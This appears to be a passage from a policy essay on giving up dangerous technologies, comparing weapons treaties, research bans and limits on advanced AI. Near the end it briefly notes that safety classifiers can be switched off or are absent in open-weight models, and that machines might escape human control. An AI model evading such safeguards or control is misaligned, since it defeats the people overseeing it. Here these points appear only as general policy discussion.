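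In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five leading AI agents the records behind 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two met about 41 percent of the criteria, although one-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that scientists use AI a great deal but get less help from it at the bench. So practical skill probably remains an obstacle for beginners. But the only large trial tested models that are now well over a year old, and the part of the obstacle caused by bad advice is already shrinking.

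### An object, a purpose, a method or a line of inquiry

Giving up a technology can mean any of four things. It can mean giving up an object, such as a bomb, or a purpose, such as holding a chemical in order to kill people. It can also mean giving up a method, so that nobody performs a certain procedure for any reason, or a line of inquiry, so that a question is left unanswered.

| Case | What people gave up, or proposed to | Kind | What stayed in use |
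|---|---|---|---|
| American germ weapons | Weapons, and preparing to use them | Object, purpose | Microbiology, defensive research |
| Swedish bomb | A planned bomb | Object, purpose | Nuclear power |
| South African bombs | Six bombs, and building more | Object, purpose | Enriched uranium, reactors |
| Argentina and Brazil | Every kind of nuclear explosive | Object, purpose | Enrichment, reactors |
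| Chemical weapons | Stockpiles, and holding any chemical as a weapon | Object, purpose | Nearly all industrial chemistry |
| Recombinant DNA | Two types of experiment, for seven months | Method | Other molecular biology |
| Heritable genome editing | Pregnancies with edited embryos, and in some countries any embryo editing | Purpose, sometimes method | Gene therapy for patients |
| Mirror bacteria | The living cell, perhaps some steps toward it | Object, perhaps method | Mirror molecules |
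| Molecular assemblers | Replicators able to live outdoors, or all molecular manufacturing | Object, or line of inquiry | Ordinary nanomaterials |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligence, large training runs, research on more capable models | Object, method, line of inquiry | Existing models, narrow systems |

All five weapons renunciations covered only weapons and work with a weapons purpose, and none gave up a whole research field. Inspectors monitor enrichment plants and chemical factories, but the treaties allow both to keep operating. Sweden came closest to giving up research when its parliament ruled out work aimed at designing a bomb, but research on protection against nuclear weapons soon blurred that limit.

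States gave up less by renouncing these weapons because they could keep using the parent science, but that also limited how much know-how they could lose. Engineers lose skills that nobody practises, and a country that enriches uranium for power stations keeps its enrichment skills in use. A ban on the whole field would erase more know-how, but it would also require states to give up far more.

### May anyone forbid an inquiry?

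Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge. He quoted Aristotle's remark that everyone by nature desires to know, and accepted that open access to information is a basic value, but he thought a clear danger of extinction was reason enough to reconsider it. Even people who value knowledge above everything else have a good reason to accept his position, since extinction would end all inquiry, including harmless research.

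Supporters of restriction also cite nuclear physics as a precedent. BioPharma-Reporter's *Transparency versus security* (2022) quotes researchers who compare modern virology with it. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all information on nuclear weapons was "restricted data" until officials declassified it. But the Act is a precedent for secrecy, which Joy was not proposing. It limited who could have the information but not what scientists could find out, and within six years Americans had secretly developed and tested a hydrogen bomb.

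Secrecy can also backfire, because censoring a particular fact shows everyone that it matters. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing a writer's conjectures about the hydrogen bomb. MacKenzie recounts that the attempt failed, drew wide attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of the writer's guesses.

Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, gave the classic defence of free research in November 1945. Joy quotes him as saying that knowledge of the world is of "intrinsic value to humanity", and that a scientist helps to spread it and is "willing to take the consequences". But the consequences usually fall on other people. John Stuart Mill, who strongly defended freedom of thought, allowed society to restrict actions that harm others, and growing a dangerous microbe is an action rather than a thought. The argument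 from free inquiry is therefore much stronger against banning books and calculations than against banning experiments.

AI research falls between the two because it is largely writing and running programs. To stop it, a state would have to monitor what people think about at work, much as MIRI's draft treaty proposes to do by interviewing researchers. This is a serious drawback even if the danger is real.

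The other main reply is that nobody can foresee what a forbidden inquiry would have discovered, as Michael Dertouzos argued against Joy. Harms are just as hard to foresee, so ignorance alone favours neither side. Sandberg's history of bans is more useful because it offers evidence about whom they stop. Decades of drug prohibition sharply reduced scientific research on the drugs, while criminals went on inventing new ones and new ways to make and smuggle them. Scientists work in the open and need grants, so they obey. A ban on research may therefore remove more benefit than danger if criminals can do the dangerous work in a shed, but it reaches the people it needs to if only a large, law-abiding laboratory can do that work.

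### Will somebody build it anyway?

All of this would matter less if every possible technology were bound to arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed something close to that in his technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg gives Leonardo's airscrew as an example, since working helicopters followed centuries later.

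The conjecture is narrower than it sounds. Sandberg points out that there are far too many possible machines for people to build them all. The conjecture is about whether an advanced civilisation could acquire any important capability it wanted. Edward Teller's gigantic bomb is therefore not a counterexample, although nobody built it. The conjecture is also conditional and sets no deadline, so no list of unbuilt technologies can refute it.

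Even if the conjecture is true, the date still matters. If the chance that somebody builds a dangerous device is 5 percent each year, the average wait is 20 years, and the chance that it remains unbuilt after 50 years is about 8 percent. If restrictions cut the yearly chance to 0.5 percent, the average wait grows to 200 years, and the chance that the device remains unbuilt after 50 years rises to about 78 percent. The conjecture could hold in both cases, but people would have much longer to prepare in the second.

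Sandberg wants to use such time to speed up protective technologies and delay risky ones, which he calls differential technology development. He suggests that the Americas might have escaped their great epidemics if Europeans had invented vaccines before they began crossing oceans. He is pessimistic about bans themselves. They tend to work when the technology needs large and visible facilities, few people want it, and one authority decides. No ban has been completely effective, and he expects somebody to develop cheap, easily hidden and deadly technologies eventually.

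### When the dangerous part cannot be separated

Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment would keep the field and give up only its dangerous applications. The weapons treaties are the best evidence that this can work, since they do much the same thing. The approach requires that people can name the dangerous part in advance and recognise it on inspection, and that the permitted work stops well short of it. Joy saw that this last condition might fail. He wrote that the final step to the atomic bomb had been large and hard, but that the final step to a self-replicating machine or organism might not be.

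The nuclear cases meet these conditions fairly well, because a country with power stations still needs a large quantity of weapons-grade material to build a bomb, and inspectors can look for it. Chlorine does not meet them at all, because waterworks need the same gas that the Syrian air force dropped, so the ban leaves a gap. Society can tolerate such a gap when each attack is limited and governments can punish the attackers afterwards.

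For mirror bacteria, the limit on research has to fall well before the creation of a living cell, and the earlier it falls, the broader the restriction becomes. Scientists can still debate where to set the limit because they know roughly which steps lead to the cell.

With general-purpose AI, the useful ability and the dangerous one are often the same. A model that can explain why an experiment failed will help a medical student and a poisoner equally well. Companies try to separate the two by purpose, using programs called safety classifiers to block dangerous requests. The trial by Hong and colleagues ran with these classifiers switched off. Using classifiers is fine-grained relinquishment in practice, and it is worth doing, but it works only while the company controls the model. Anyone who has a copy of an open-weight model can run it without them.

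Filters also do nothing about the danger that troubled Joy most in robotics, that machines might escape human control. That danger would come from the machines' abilities, whatever their makers intended. Governments would have to limit those abilities by restricting the training runs and research that produce them. MIRI's draft exempts narrow systems but would still stop work on better general-purpose models, including those scientists want for medicine.
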